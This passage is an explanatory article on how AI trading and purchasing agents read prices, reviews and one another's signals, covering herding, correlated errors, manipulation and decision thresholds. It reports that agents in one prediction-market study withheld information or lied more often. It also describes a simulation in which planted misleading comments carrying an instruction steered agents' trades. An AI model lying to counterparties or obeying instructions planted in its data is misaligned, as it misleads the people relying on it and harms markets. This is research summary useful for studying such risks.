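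Real prices also move for unrelated reasons, so a fall can't prove that others haven't traded on the news. Suppose the price rises 80% of the time when they have and 50% of the time when they haven't. A rise then increases the chance that they have from 50% to 62%, and a fall reduces it to 29%.

Peress and Schmidt tested the idea on shares traded in New York from 1993 to 2014. After a price rise, buying moved prices less than selling did, as one would expect if dealers suspected that the buyers had old news. After a fall, selling moved prices less than buying did. The difference shrank just after companies announced their earnings, when everyone had a clearer idea of what information the price already included. INSEAD Knowledge's *What's in the Price?* adds that the difference was larger for complex companies and smaller for orders from ordinary investors, who are less likely to have new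 private information.

News that sounds official may still be old. Kargarzadeh and colleagues matched 17,510 rumours to the next ordinary story on the same subject. On average, the price moved 0.36% in the rumour's direction on the day of the rumour and only 0.01% on the day of the later story. They also found that 55% of all articles repeated or followed up a story already running. Traders sometimes respond to old news anyway, and *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) cites Tetlock's finding that these price moves reverse within a week.

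AI models have not reliably judged what information a price already reflects. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), the model d1-ultra classified 5,021 events as underreactions to news. Prices had moved against the news on the day and still had not caught up 20 trading days later. When a price doesn't rise on apparently good news, others may know something the model doesn't.

An agent that buys parts instead of shares can make a similar mistake by counting the same evidence twice. If another customer tells it about a cracked seal, and that customer also wrote one of the bad reviews, the conversation adds little evidence beyond the rating. The agent would have new evidence if its own staff found a cracked seal in last week's delivery.

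### Updating the supplier example

After the supplier's rating fell from 4.6 to 3.8, the agent put the chance of a real quality failure at 35%. Suppose it now makes three observations. The likelihood ratios, again invented, compare a quality failure with all the other explanations together.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a quality failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | – | 35% |
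| Ratings on an unconnected site also fell | 4 | 69% |
| The low ratings come from verified buyers | 3 | 87% |
| They all arrived within one hour | 0.5 | 77% |

The combined ratio is 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6. It raises the odds of a failure from 0.55 to 3.3, a probability of about 77%. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent once the agent knows whether there was a failure.

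Copying between the two sites would weaken the evidence. Suppose the second site's rating falls after 60% of real failures and in 15% of other cases, which gives the ratio of 4. If there is also a 30% chance that its users copy the first site, those percentages rise to 72% and 40.5%. The ratio then drops to 1.8 and the final probability to 59%.

Multiplication can also understate the evidence, because "no failure" covers both attacks and platform faults. Suppose the two favourable observations have these probabilities:

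| Explanation | Unconnected site also falls | Low ratings come from verified buyers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality failure | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Review attack | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Platform fault | 3% | 54% | 1.6% |

Taken separately, the observations still have ratios of 4 and 3. But an attack seldom produces verified reviews and a fault seldom affects another site, so neither explains both observations well. The joint ratio is therefore about 26, rather than the 12 obtained by multiplying the separate ratios, and the chance of a failure, after allowing for the one-hour burst, is 88%. The agent can avoid this error by updating each explanation separately and adding up the results at the end.

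An attacker who knows the tests can prepare for them, for example by buying a few parts and posting on both sites. In the simpler calculation, if half of all attackers do this and produce the first two observations as often as a real failure would, the joint ratio for those observations falls from 12 to 3, and the chance of a failure falls from 77% to 45%. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly help. Prepared attackers make up about 27% of the cases without a failure, so if they can always pass the tests, the joint ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.7. Tests are more useful if they are hard to fake or use information the attacker can't reach, such as the agent's own inspection records.

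### Tests that come too late

An agent can check for earlier news, activity before the jump and prices on other exchanges within seconds or minutes. Other checks take longer. Aubrun and colleagues classify each jump using the full hour of trading after it, by which time a flash crash may be over. Savor counts analysts' reports published up to a day after the move, so an agent that trades on the same day can't know which group the move belongs to. When returns were measured from a day later, the difference between the groups was smaller but still significant, so an agent that can wait could still use it.

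Checking whether the price reverses is the slowest of the market tests. It takes days or weeks, and even then most unexplained moves reverse only slightly. Sales figures can take a year, and investigators may need months to identify a trader. These results come too late for tonight's order, but an agent that records them can gradually replace invented ratios like 4 and 3 with measured ones.

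## How do AI agents react to one another's signals in experiments?

Researchers experimenting with language-model agents can choose each agent's private information and repeat the same situation with the other agents' choices hidden. This helps distinguish copying, where an agent changes its choice after seeing what others did, from cases where agents make the same choice because they share training or inputs.

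The experiments in this section were all simulations run with models older than today's strongest, so their percentages don't measure how agents behave in live markets.

### Inferring what others know from a price

Galanis tested whether language models can work out one another's private information in a prediction market. Three agents take turns trading a contract whose payoff depends on three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be yes or no. Together, the agents know all three facts. An algorithm sets the price and takes the other side of each trade, as on Manifold. An agent that cares only about its current trade does best by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability.

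In the easiest version, three agents each know one yes-or-no fact, and the contract pays 1 if at least two of the facts are yes. Suppose all three are yes. The first agent knows of one yes, so it moves the price to 0.75. It would have moved the price to 0.25 if its fact had been a no, so the second agent can infer the first fact from the price. The second agent's own fact is also a yes, so it knows the contract will pay 1 and moves the price to 1.

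In the hardest version, agents have to learn from a price that doesn't move. The contract pays only if exactly two facts are yes, and each agent knows two facts instead of one. All three facts are yes, so the contract will pay nothing. Perfect reasoners would trade as follows:

1. The first agent knows that facts 2 and 3 are yes, but not whether fact 1 is. It moves the price to 0.5. If facts 2 and 3 had both been no, it would have moved the price to 0.
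2. The second agent knows that facts 1 and 3 are yes, so it leaves the price at 0.5. If fact 3 had been a no, the first agent's trade would have told it that fact 2 was a yes, and it would have moved the price to 1.
3. The third agent knows that facts 1 and 2 are yes. Because the second agent didn't move the price to 1, fact 3 must also be a yes, so the third agent moves the price to 0.

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. In the two easier versions, the median market ended with a probability of almost 1 on the right answer. That probability was 0.73 in a harder version and 0.5 in the hardest, no better than a coin toss. The weakest teams moved the price towards 0.75 in both harder versions, although the contract paid 1 in one and nothing in the other. Their apparent success where it paid 1 was therefore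 probably luck.

Galanis ran another 576 markets in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the right answer more often in the three easier versions, but not in the hardest:

| Final price in the hardest version | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the right answer | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
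| Within 0.1 of the wrong answer | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Anywhere else | 13.4% | 12.6% | 6.9% |

The more capable models mostly hedged instead of making confident errors. Hedging protects a trader from large losses but can mislead someone who reads the price. A price of 0.5 usually suggests that nobody knows much, but in these markets the three agents together knew the answer for certain.

Letting the agents post public comments didn't make prices detectably more accurate, perhaps because the agents revealed so little. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40. Agents were more open about their information in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible last rounds, even in markets they knew would last nine rounds. Galanis gave a later group of agents a summary of the first results. Prices didn't become more accurate, and the agents withheld information or lied more often.

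Galanis compares these limits with earlier experiments on people, who rarely reason more than two steps about what others know. The similarity is only rough because no people traded in these markets.

### When the private signal is explicit

A Federal Reserve study tested the opposite danger, that agents would follow the market and neglect their own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run on financial professionals, this time using four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Each agent had a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see the price and the earlier trades. An agent counted as herding only if it traded with the majority regardless of its private signal.

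In one set of markets, everyone knew that an event had changed the asset's value. In the other, only informed traders knew, which in Avery and Zemsky's model can make herding profitable. Hansen and Lee (2026) later presented the full results:

| Decision | People, event known | Models, event known | People, event uncertain | Models, event uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
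| Traded with the majority whatever the signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Traded against the majority whatever the signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

Most of the remaining decisions involved not trading on at least one of the two possible signals.

The models avoided herding partly because they ignored useful evidence. In one market, Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw four purchases, one sale and a price of 62. It used only its signal's accuracy to value the asset, at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. Using the earlier trades as well would have raised those values to 96 and 83, so it should have bought in either case. Herding was the most profitable choice in 37% of the decisions with an uncertain event, but the models never herded. Ren and colleagues caution that an agent's stated reasoning can misrepresent why it acted, although here the calculation matches the trades.

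When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximizing profit, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and herding was the best choice each time. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0 in the experiment's currency. Knowing which model an agent uses is therefore not enough to predict whether it will herd, because its owner may have changed the instructions.

The way signals were presented also affected the models' decisions. Models followed their signals in 98.5% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but in only 50.8% when the colours were swapped. In another 25% of decisions with the colours swapped, they would have bought on bad news and sold on good news. An experiment with neutral labels may therefore overstate how well an agent handles information that looks misleading.

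### When popularity builds on itself

Models had much less definite private information in a repeat of the Music Lab experiment. In the original, by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets, or "worlds". In most worlds they could see how often others had downloaded each song. Songs that were already popular attracted more downloads, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

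In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and several smaller ones, with 48 newly generated songs. Each agent had a short description of a person's age, country and favourite kinds of music. It chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation immediately raised the count that later agents saw.

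For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the counts beside songs listed in random order, which the researchers call weak influence. In the eight worlds with strong influence, agents saw the counts beside songs listed in order of popularity. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

The researchers measured how far each world departed from the model's independent choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

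D = sum over all songs of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a song's share of recommendations when agents can see the counts, and q is its share when they can't. Suppose the 48 songs would be equally popular without counts. If one song gets 20% of recommendations with counts visible and the others share the rest equally, D is 0.29. If it gets 40%, D is 0.89. D roughly triples when the song's share doubles, so a divergence nine times as large doesn't mean that nine times as many agents are copying.

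On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people had under weak influence, and about four times as far under strong influence, when popular songs came first. The models diverged more under strong influence, but people's divergence grew by a larger factor, probably because people paid much more attention to songs near the top of the list.

Early choices had lasting effects. In all 13 models under strong influence, and in 12 under weak influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the model's own independent preferences did. In 15 of 16 worlds, human choices moved closer to independent preferences during the second half of the experiment. Model choices moved closer in some cases and further away in others, with an average change close to zero under strong influence. A longer experiment might still have brought them closer.

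More capable models were less susceptible. Under strong influence, the correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its divergence was −0.85. GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. Under weak influence the correlation was −0.55, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

People and agents did slightly different tasks. People listened to songs, decided how many to sample and chose which to download, while the agents read lyrics, always sampled four songs and made recommendations. Letting agents sample 12 songs rather than four reduced the divergence, though the main patterns remained. Because the tasks differed, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as only a rough benchmark. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model received the same songs and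 instructions.

In simpler experiments on conformity, a model sees other agents' answers before giving its own, but its answer doesn't affect what anyone else sees. Hashemi and colleagues review several of these experiments. Weng and colleagues (2025) found conformity in all 11 models they tested, though larger models were more independent. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that models conformed more when their peers were numerous and confident, and when the models were unsure. In tests by Qu and colleagues (2026), seeing wrong answers hurt more than seeing right answers helped.

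Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 models and found that most measures that helped them resist other agents' wrong answers also made them less receptive to right ones. Extra reasoning improved both resistance and receptiveness on questions a model could work out, but the trade-off remained on harder science questions and factual recall questions.

### Moving together without copying

Agents that can't see one another may still make the same choices. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, one model at a time. The scenarios varied the gap between price and fundamental value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, the researchers estimated how strongly its trades responded to the price gap, then examined the part of its trading that this response didn't explain.

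These unexplained parts were more closely correlated between more capable models. A pair's average capability and whether both models came from the same company together explained 48% to 58% of the differences in correlation, depending on the capability measure. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. The result is less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs of models, because one unusual model would affect six of the pairs.

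Ross and colleagues use a formula to show why the correlation matters. Suppose N agents trade, and the unexplained part of each agent's trades has a variance of σ². If ρ is the average correlation between those parts, their average has this variance:

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, σ² was about 0.021 and the second term 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. The average of eight such agents would have a variance of 0.0114, compared with 0.0026 for eight independent agents. The same calculation gives the effective number of independent opinions, which here could never exceed about 2.1.

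Greater capability raises this minimum risk only if ρ rises by a larger factor than σ² falls. For example, if ρ rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while σ² fell from 0.03 to 0.015, the minimum would drop from 0.012 to 0.009. Two models may also respond to the same analyst's view because it is worth considering, so the unexplained part isn't necessarily a mistake.

The agents then traded in a simulated market with noise traders. Fundamental value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents received a noisy estimate of it. As agents replaced noise traders, the price followed fundamental value more closely. With only agents trading, the average gap between price and fundamental value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it traded most cautiously on the gaps it saw.

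Reacting alike became harmful when every agent received the same misleading commentary. Each round included eight comments claiming that the estimate of value was 25–30% too high and advising agents to use a lower figure. After fundamental value rose to 120, an agent that believed the comments would value the asset at about 92 to 96, so at a price of 100 it would sell when it should buy.

With neutral commentary, every order pushed the price in the right direction. With misleading comments, the share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. When only agents were trading with these comments, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. The comments included an instruction, so the experiment partly tests whether agents obey text in their data. The effect was large, but the experiment used only three runs per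 setting.

Mixing models from different companies would not have solved this problem, because all the agents would still have read the same comments. Even without comments, identical starting conditions can make agents behave alike. These agents began with the same cash and holdings, so they tended to reach their trading limits at about the same time.

Agents that react alike can do badly even when none of them supplies false information. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested this in *Crowded at the Frontier* with the minority game, in which players choose between two sides at the same time and those on the less crowded side win. Eleven agents played 100 rounds, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained one point and losers lost one. The agents saw which side had won each of the last three rounds, but never another agent's current choice.

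A single Pro agent averaged 0.11 points more per round than the Flash-Lite agents. With two or three Pro agents this advantage disappeared, and six Pro agents did 0.33 points worse than the others. Eleven Pro agents playing together lost an average of 0.40 points each per round, compared with the roughly 0.25 they would have lost by tossing coins.

In the mixed groups, the correlation between Pro agents' choices was 0.22 to 0.25, while the correlation between Flash-Lite agents' choices was close to zero. The Pro agents seem to have drawn similar conclusions from the same history and crowded onto the same side. The researchers gave each agent a private random number to use to vary its choices. This reduced the correlation in groups with two or six Pro agents, but didn't restore the Pro agents' advantage.

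Chong and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot, with only one to three runs per setting. The advantage of a single Pro agent could easily be chance, but the loss with six appeared in both runs. They also cite a larger experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, who paired each of 16 models with a copy of itself and rewarded the two for choosing differently. The copies still made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

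### How a few agents can tip a group

A few agents that never change their view can also shift the majority's. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents agree on a name. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten and scored points if their choices matched. Each agent remembered its last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

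The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. Every group settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Groups chose some letters more often than others, even when the agents had shown no initial preference for them. An agent's first answer therefore doesn't reliably predict what a group of its copies will choose.

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had settled on one of two names and added committed agents, which always used the other name. With enough committed agents, the whole group switched. It took more of them when the group had settled on the name it would naturally have favoured. Earlier experiments on people suggest a threshold of about 25% of the group, and theoretical models give 10–40%.

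A simplified calculation shows how such a change can look sudden. Suppose the group is very large, and an ordinary agent uses the new name whenever at least three of its last five partners did. If 15% of agents are committed to the new name, its use levels off at about 20%. If 17% are committed, the whole group eventually switches:

| Round | Share using the new name |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 27% |
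| 20 | 33% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 28 | 57% |
| 31 | 98% |

The committed agents had been there from the start, so an observer looking for a cause just before the jump in round 25 would find none.

Later work has tested the threshold in other groups. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that the threshold approached the value predicted by a simple theoretical model as groups grew larger, for every language model and pair of names tested. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) compares committed agents placed at the best-connected points of a network, at the least-connected ones or at random. Its thresholds are not directly comparable with those in *Indirect tipping*, because it uses the smallest share that changes the consensus in half of 200 runs, while *Indirect tipping* uses the smallest share that leads everyone to adopt the new name.

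Critics argued that the original results could reflect descriptions of such games in the models' training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends using a standard game because it allows comparison with people and theory. It also notes that groups developed preferences their members had not shown individually. Knowing the game in advance would help explain why agents converged, but it would less easily explain why they favoured particular letters.

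No name is more correct than another, so the group isn't wrong to switch. Agents discussing a fact would have some reason to resist a committed minority if they had evidence of their own. The experiment therefore shows that a few agents can change a majority's view, but not how many it would take to change its view of a supplier's quality.

### Why the results differ

The Federal Reserve study found no herding under its basic instructions, and the song experiment found a great deal. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

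| Experiment | Agent's own information | What limits following others | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | A signal with a stated accuracy of 70% | The price rises as others buy | Same experiment |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Impressions of titles and lyrics | Nothing | Similar task, with several differences |

Explicit signals plausibly explain part of this. A model that knows its signal is right 70% of the time can calculate a value and compare it with the price, while an agent choosing among song titles has little information of its own to weigh against a visible count. Zhu and colleagues' finding that unsure models conform more supports this explanation. But neither experiment varied how explicit the private information was while keeping everything else the same.

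Feedback matters too, although both experiments had some. In the trading experiment, each purchase made the next one more expensive, and a market had only eight rounds. In the song experiment, agents could follow popularity without penalty, and 720 of them acted in turn, so the effects of even a slight tendency to copy could build up. Hashemi and colleagues didn't test agents with fixed popularity counts, which would have shown how much of the divergence came from each agent's susceptibility and how much from accumulation.

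The difference in human tasks weakens the claim that models herd more than people. But it can't explain why models followed one another in one experiment and not in the other, because both results come from the models' own behaviour.

More capable models diverged less in the song experiment, but their unexplained behaviour was more correlated in the scenarios that Ross and colleagues used. These results can both be true, because the first concerns agents copying one another and the second concerns agents reacting alike. If capable agents suddenly move together, a common input may be a more likely cause than imitation, although no experiment has measured both tendencies in the same agents.

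Researchers can separate copying from common reactions by hiding the agents' choices from one another. Only the common reactions should then continue, as they did on the first day of the simulated freight market, when most GPT agents picked the same haulier. Researchers can also repeat the experiment and see whether different options win, as happened with the songs. An observer of a real market sees only one history and has to rely on timing. If all the agents trade within the same second, the observer may not be able to tell whether they read the same headline or copied the first seller.

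## What should the agent do before it knows the cause?

After the supplier's rating fell, the agent estimated a 35% chance of a real quality failure, and three more observations raised that estimate to 77%. To choose an action, the agent also needs to know how much harm it would do by acting on a false alarm or by missing a real failure.

Suppose that switching to another supplier costs 10, staying with a supplier whose parts have failed costs 100, and an inspection that always gives the right answer costs 3. (These costs are invented too.) If p is the chance of a failure, the expected costs are:

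- **Stay:** 100p
- **Switch:** 10
- **Inspect first:** 3 + 10p, because the agent then switches only if the parts have failed

Inspecting has a lower expected loss than staying when p is above 3 ÷ 90, or about 3%. It has a lower expected loss than switching when p is below 70%.

| Chance of a quality failure | Stay | Switch | Inspect first | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, an ordinary day | 1 | 10 | 3.1 | Stay |
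| 35%, after the rating fell | 35 | 10 | 6.5 | Inspect |
| 77%, after three more observations | 77 | 10 | 10.7 | Switch |

Refining the estimate matters only when it moves the estimate across one of these limits. Allowing for copying between the two rating sites lowered it from 77% to 59%, which changes the best action from switching to inspecting. Updating each explanation separately raised it from 77% to 88%, where switching is still best. Errors close to a limit do little harm, because the two actions have similar losses there. At 69%, the loss is 9.9 for inspecting and 10 for switching.

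The limits depend on what is being ordered. If a failed batch of brake hoses would cost 10,000, inspection is worthwhile once the chance of failure reaches 0.03%, so the agent should inspect every batch, even on ordinary days. The upper limit stays at 70%, because switching and inspecting both avoid the bad parts. If a failed order of printer paper would cost 8, the agent should never pay 10 to switch, so an inspection would be wasted.

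Splitting the order between two suppliers helps only if the damage from a failure grows faster than the size of the order. If half an order costs half as much to switch and does half as much damage when it fails, the cost of splitting is always between the costs of staying and switching. But suppose the buyer has enough stock to cover most of a half order, so a failure costs 20. Splitting then costs 5 + 20p, where p is the chance of a failure. If the agent can't inspect, splitting is the best choice when p is between about 6% and 25%.

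### When to stop checking

Real inspections miss some failures. Suppose this one misses a fifth of them but never raises a false alarm. At a 35% chance of failure, inspecting once then has an expected cost of 12.8, which is more than switching at once. If the agent inspects again whenever the first inspection finds nothing, and the two inspections err independently, the expected cost falls to 9.92, slightly less than switching. The value of an inspection therefore depends on what the agent can do afterwards.

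The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a general method for such decisions in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The observer updates the likelihood ratio after each observation until it passes an upper or lower limit. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent and there are only two explanations, each with known probabilities for the observations.

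Deciding when to stop as observations come in can greatly reduce how many the agent needs. Suppose each observation is right 70% of the time and the agent stops once one side leads by four. It will be right 97% of the time after about nine observations on average. An agent that fixed the number in advance would need 19 to be equally accurate.

Independence matters here as much as it did when the agent multiplied likelihood ratios. If reviewers copy one another, a lead of four may provide little more information than a lead of two. The limits should also let the agent stop on weaker evidence when each observation takes more time or resources.

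### When faster agents act first

Waiting can make switching more expensive if others act in the meantime. Suppose the inspection takes a day, other buyers have seen the same fall in the rating, and the alternative supplier has limited capacity. If switching will cost 16 tomorrow, inspecting first costs 3 + 16p on average. When p is 35%, that is 8.6, still less than the 10 it costs to switch now. If switching will cost 30 tomorrow, inspecting first costs 13.5 on average, so the agent should switch immediately.

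The agent has the same opinion of the supplier in both cases but expects different behavior from other buyers. If all the buyers expect a rush and switch early to avoid it, they cause the rush, and a supplier that did nothing wrong loses its customers.

An agent can also overestimate how much it loses by waiting. If the fastest traders finish reacting to news within a second, a language-model agent that needs 20 seconds to read a headline has already missed the quick profit. It may then lose little more by taking another ten minutes to check the headline.

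### The cost of suspicion

Being too suspicious can do as much harm as being too trusting. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2021) reports an experiment that measured this harm. In each of 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, eight traders and four managers took part in 14 markets. In each market, one of three possible states was true. Half the traders learned that one of the two false states could be ruled out, and the other half learned this about the second false state, so together they could identify the true one. They had two minutes to trade three contracts, one for each state. The contract for the true state paid 10, and the others paid nothing.

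The managers saw the price of every trade, then voted for one of three policies or a safe option. The policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400, a wrong policy lost 400, and the safe option earned 100. A manager should therefore vote for a policy only when at least 62.5% sure that it is right.

In some markets, two of the traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 if the managers chose a policy the manipulators knew was wrong. In half the sessions, everyone learned before each market whether it contained manipulators. In the other half, managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance it did.

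| | No manipulators, and everyone knows | No manipulators, but people suspect them | Manipulators, and everyone knows | Manipulators, but people only suspect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price pointed to the true state | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes for the policy with the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Votes for a different policy | 8% | 11% | 30% | 21% |
| Votes for the safe option | 2% | 13% | 11% | 21% |

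When people suspected manipulators but there were none, the highest price was as reliable as it was without suspicion, but managers used it less. Always following it would have earned them an average of 374, but their actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less. The safe option was worth 100, so they gave up half of the possible gain over it. When managers knew there were no manipulators, their votes were worth 312 out of a possible 343, only 9% less. Suspicion probably explains most of the difference, though prices also varied somewhat more in the markets where people suspected manipulators, which may have made managers more nervous.

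Managers did even worse when there really were manipulators. Following the highest price would still have earned about 200 when everyone knew about the manipulators and about 140 when people only suspected them. The managers' votes were worth less than 100 in both cases, so always choosing the safe option would have earned more. They lost money because many voted for a policy the market considered less likely, not because they were too cautious. Doubt about a signal is a reason to rely on it less, but it isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion.

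A manager who didn't know whether manipulators were present should still have followed the market. In those sessions, the highest price was right about 80% of the time, above the 62.5% needed to justify following it. The highest price was more reliable when it was far above the others. In markets with manipulators where it was at least four times the next price, it was right in 25 of 28 cases.

In 5 of the 14 sessions, however, the safe option would have earned more than following prices in the markets with manipulators. Choo and colleagues also found no sign that managers improved with experience, although the managers learned the true state after every market. An agent can record how often a signal was right, as these managers could have done, and compare that frequency with its threshold instead of relying on general mistrust.

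### Committing in advance to trust a signal less

The managers in this experiment couldn't influence how hard the manipulators tried, but a large buyer or rating platform sometimes can. Frankel and Kartik argue in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022) that people manipulate a signal more when decisions depend more heavily on it. A decision-maker can therefore make the signal more accurate by committing in advance to give it less weight than its accuracy would justify.

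This example applies the formula from the earlier market calculations to invented numbers. The agent estimates a value with a variance of 4 by multiplying each surprise in the signal by a weight, w. Manipulators add noise with a variance of 16w², so the noise increases as the agent relies more on the signal.

| The agent's rule | Weight | Noise variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
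| Use the best weight for the noise it expects | 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.00 |
| Commit to a lower weight | 0.42 | 2.8 | 1.84 |
| Promise 0.42, then use the best weight for the cleaner signal | 0.59 | 2.8 | 1.65, until manipulators notice |

At a weight of 0.5, the agent is using the signal as well as it can, given the noise. Lowering the weight slightly therefore does it almost no harm, and makes manipulation less rewarding and the signal cleaner. But once the signal is cleaner, the agent would do better by giving it a weight of 0.59. If manipulators expect that, they won't hold back, and the agent ends up at 0.5 again. To avoid this, the agent needs a rule that it can't quietly change, such as a published formula.

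The argument fails for most agents because they are too small to influence manipulators. If one of a thousand buyers lowers its weight to 0.42, manipulators won't notice, so the noise variance stays at 4 and that buyer's error rises from 2.00 to 2.05. A secret rule also fails, because manipulators can't respond to a rule they don't know about.

Giving a signal less weight also doesn't reduce noise that is unrelated to how much readers rely on the signal. A fund that has to raise cash will sell no matter how much attention others pay to the price. If fake reviews cost almost nothing, as in the blockchain records that Xiong and colleagues examined, sellers may keep buying them as long as anyone reads the ratings. If every manipulator shifts the signal by the same known amount, the agent can subtract that amount instead. A fixed low weight is also risky in emergencies, because the agent would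 discount a true warning about brake hoses too.

### Averages that resist planted values

Even a small agent can choose how to combine the estimates it receives. Suppose nine agents estimate a part's value at 100 and a manipulator plants two estimates of 200. The mean is 118, but the median, the middle value in sorted order, is still 100. Raising the planted values to 2,000 would lift the mean to 445 without changing the median.

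Honest estimates usually differ, which gives a manipulator a little influence over the median. If the nine honest estimates run from 92 to 108 in steps of 2, the two planted ones move the median from 100 to 102. Eight would move it to 108, the highest honest value. The median can't go higher while honest estimates are in the majority, but ten planted estimates would move it to 200.

When nobody is cheating, the median can be less accurate than the mean. For a large number of independent estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, the variance of the median's error is about 57% larger. The trimmed mean is a compromise that drops a few of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The number to drop depends on how many fakes the agent expects.

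A median doesn't help when most of the honest agents are wrong. If all eleven agents read the same false headline, their median is as wrong as any single estimate, and agents that share training may make the same mistake even without a false headline. A median can also hide the estimates of a better-informed minority. If the two estimates of 200 came from the only agents that had examined the part, taking the median would discard the best evidence available.

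The same problem arises with the supplier's reviews. Suppose the supplier had 14 five-star, 4 four-star and 2 three-star ratings, an average of 4.6. Six one-star reviews lower the average to 3.8, but the median stays at 5. Ignoring the six reviews is correct if they are fake, but an agent that relies only on the median would miss a warning if they come from the first customers to receive cracked parts. The agent can use the median as its estimate and still treat the six reviews as a reason to inspect.

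### When every agent follows the same rule

A rule that works for one agent can do damage when thousands adopt it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* points out that firms' collective behaviour can threaten financial stability even when each firm manages its own risks well. If every agent sells after an unexplained fall, they deepen it. If they all pause instead, those who still have to trade may find almost nobody to trade with, as happened with shares such as Accenture's in 2010.

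*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates this problem for automated wealth management, with AI agents managing the savings of many clients. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the client's risk every day and trades. The market contains 20 shares, with underlying returns drawn from 33 years of American data. The agents are simple programs rather than language models, but Kohli set the similarity of their views using the correlations that Ross and colleagues measured.

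Half of the agents use a volatility target. For a client with 60% of the portfolio in shares, the target is 12% a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 16%, the agent cuts the client's shares to 12 ÷ 16, or three quarters, of the usual amount. Separately, 30% of the agents halve a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Both rules protect the client but also make many agents sell at the same time.

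Kohli found that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' own trading caused a fall of more than 1.4% when they held 5% of the market, and more than 2.2% when they held 15%. This danger would hardly show in ordinary statistics, since the index's annual volatility was 19.7% with agents holding 15% of the market and 19.5% without them.

Kohli then tested several ways to reduce the selling:

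| Measure | Change in the extreme fall caused by agents |
|---|---|
| Spread clients equally over ten AI providers | 0% (±5) |
| Make advice much more personal | +6% (±3) |
| Add a lot of random variation to each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Cap agents' trading when their total gets too large | −35% (±4) |
| Give clients different settings for their risk rules | −52% (±6) |
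| Combine the last three measures | −63% (±4) |

Using more providers made no difference because agents' opinions mainly affect which shares they prefer. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's, so the market as a whole barely moves. The whole market falls when risk rules make agents sell everything at once, and those rules react to the same prices whichever AI model a client uses. Random variation made things worse because agents traded far more, which also cost their clients money.

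Provider diversity did help against a different danger, false information reaching one provider's clients. When Kohli gave these clients false pessimistic information, the market fell by about 1.05% if their provider served 80% of all clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%. When all providers received the false information, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of the number of providers, but the combined measures roughly halved that fall.

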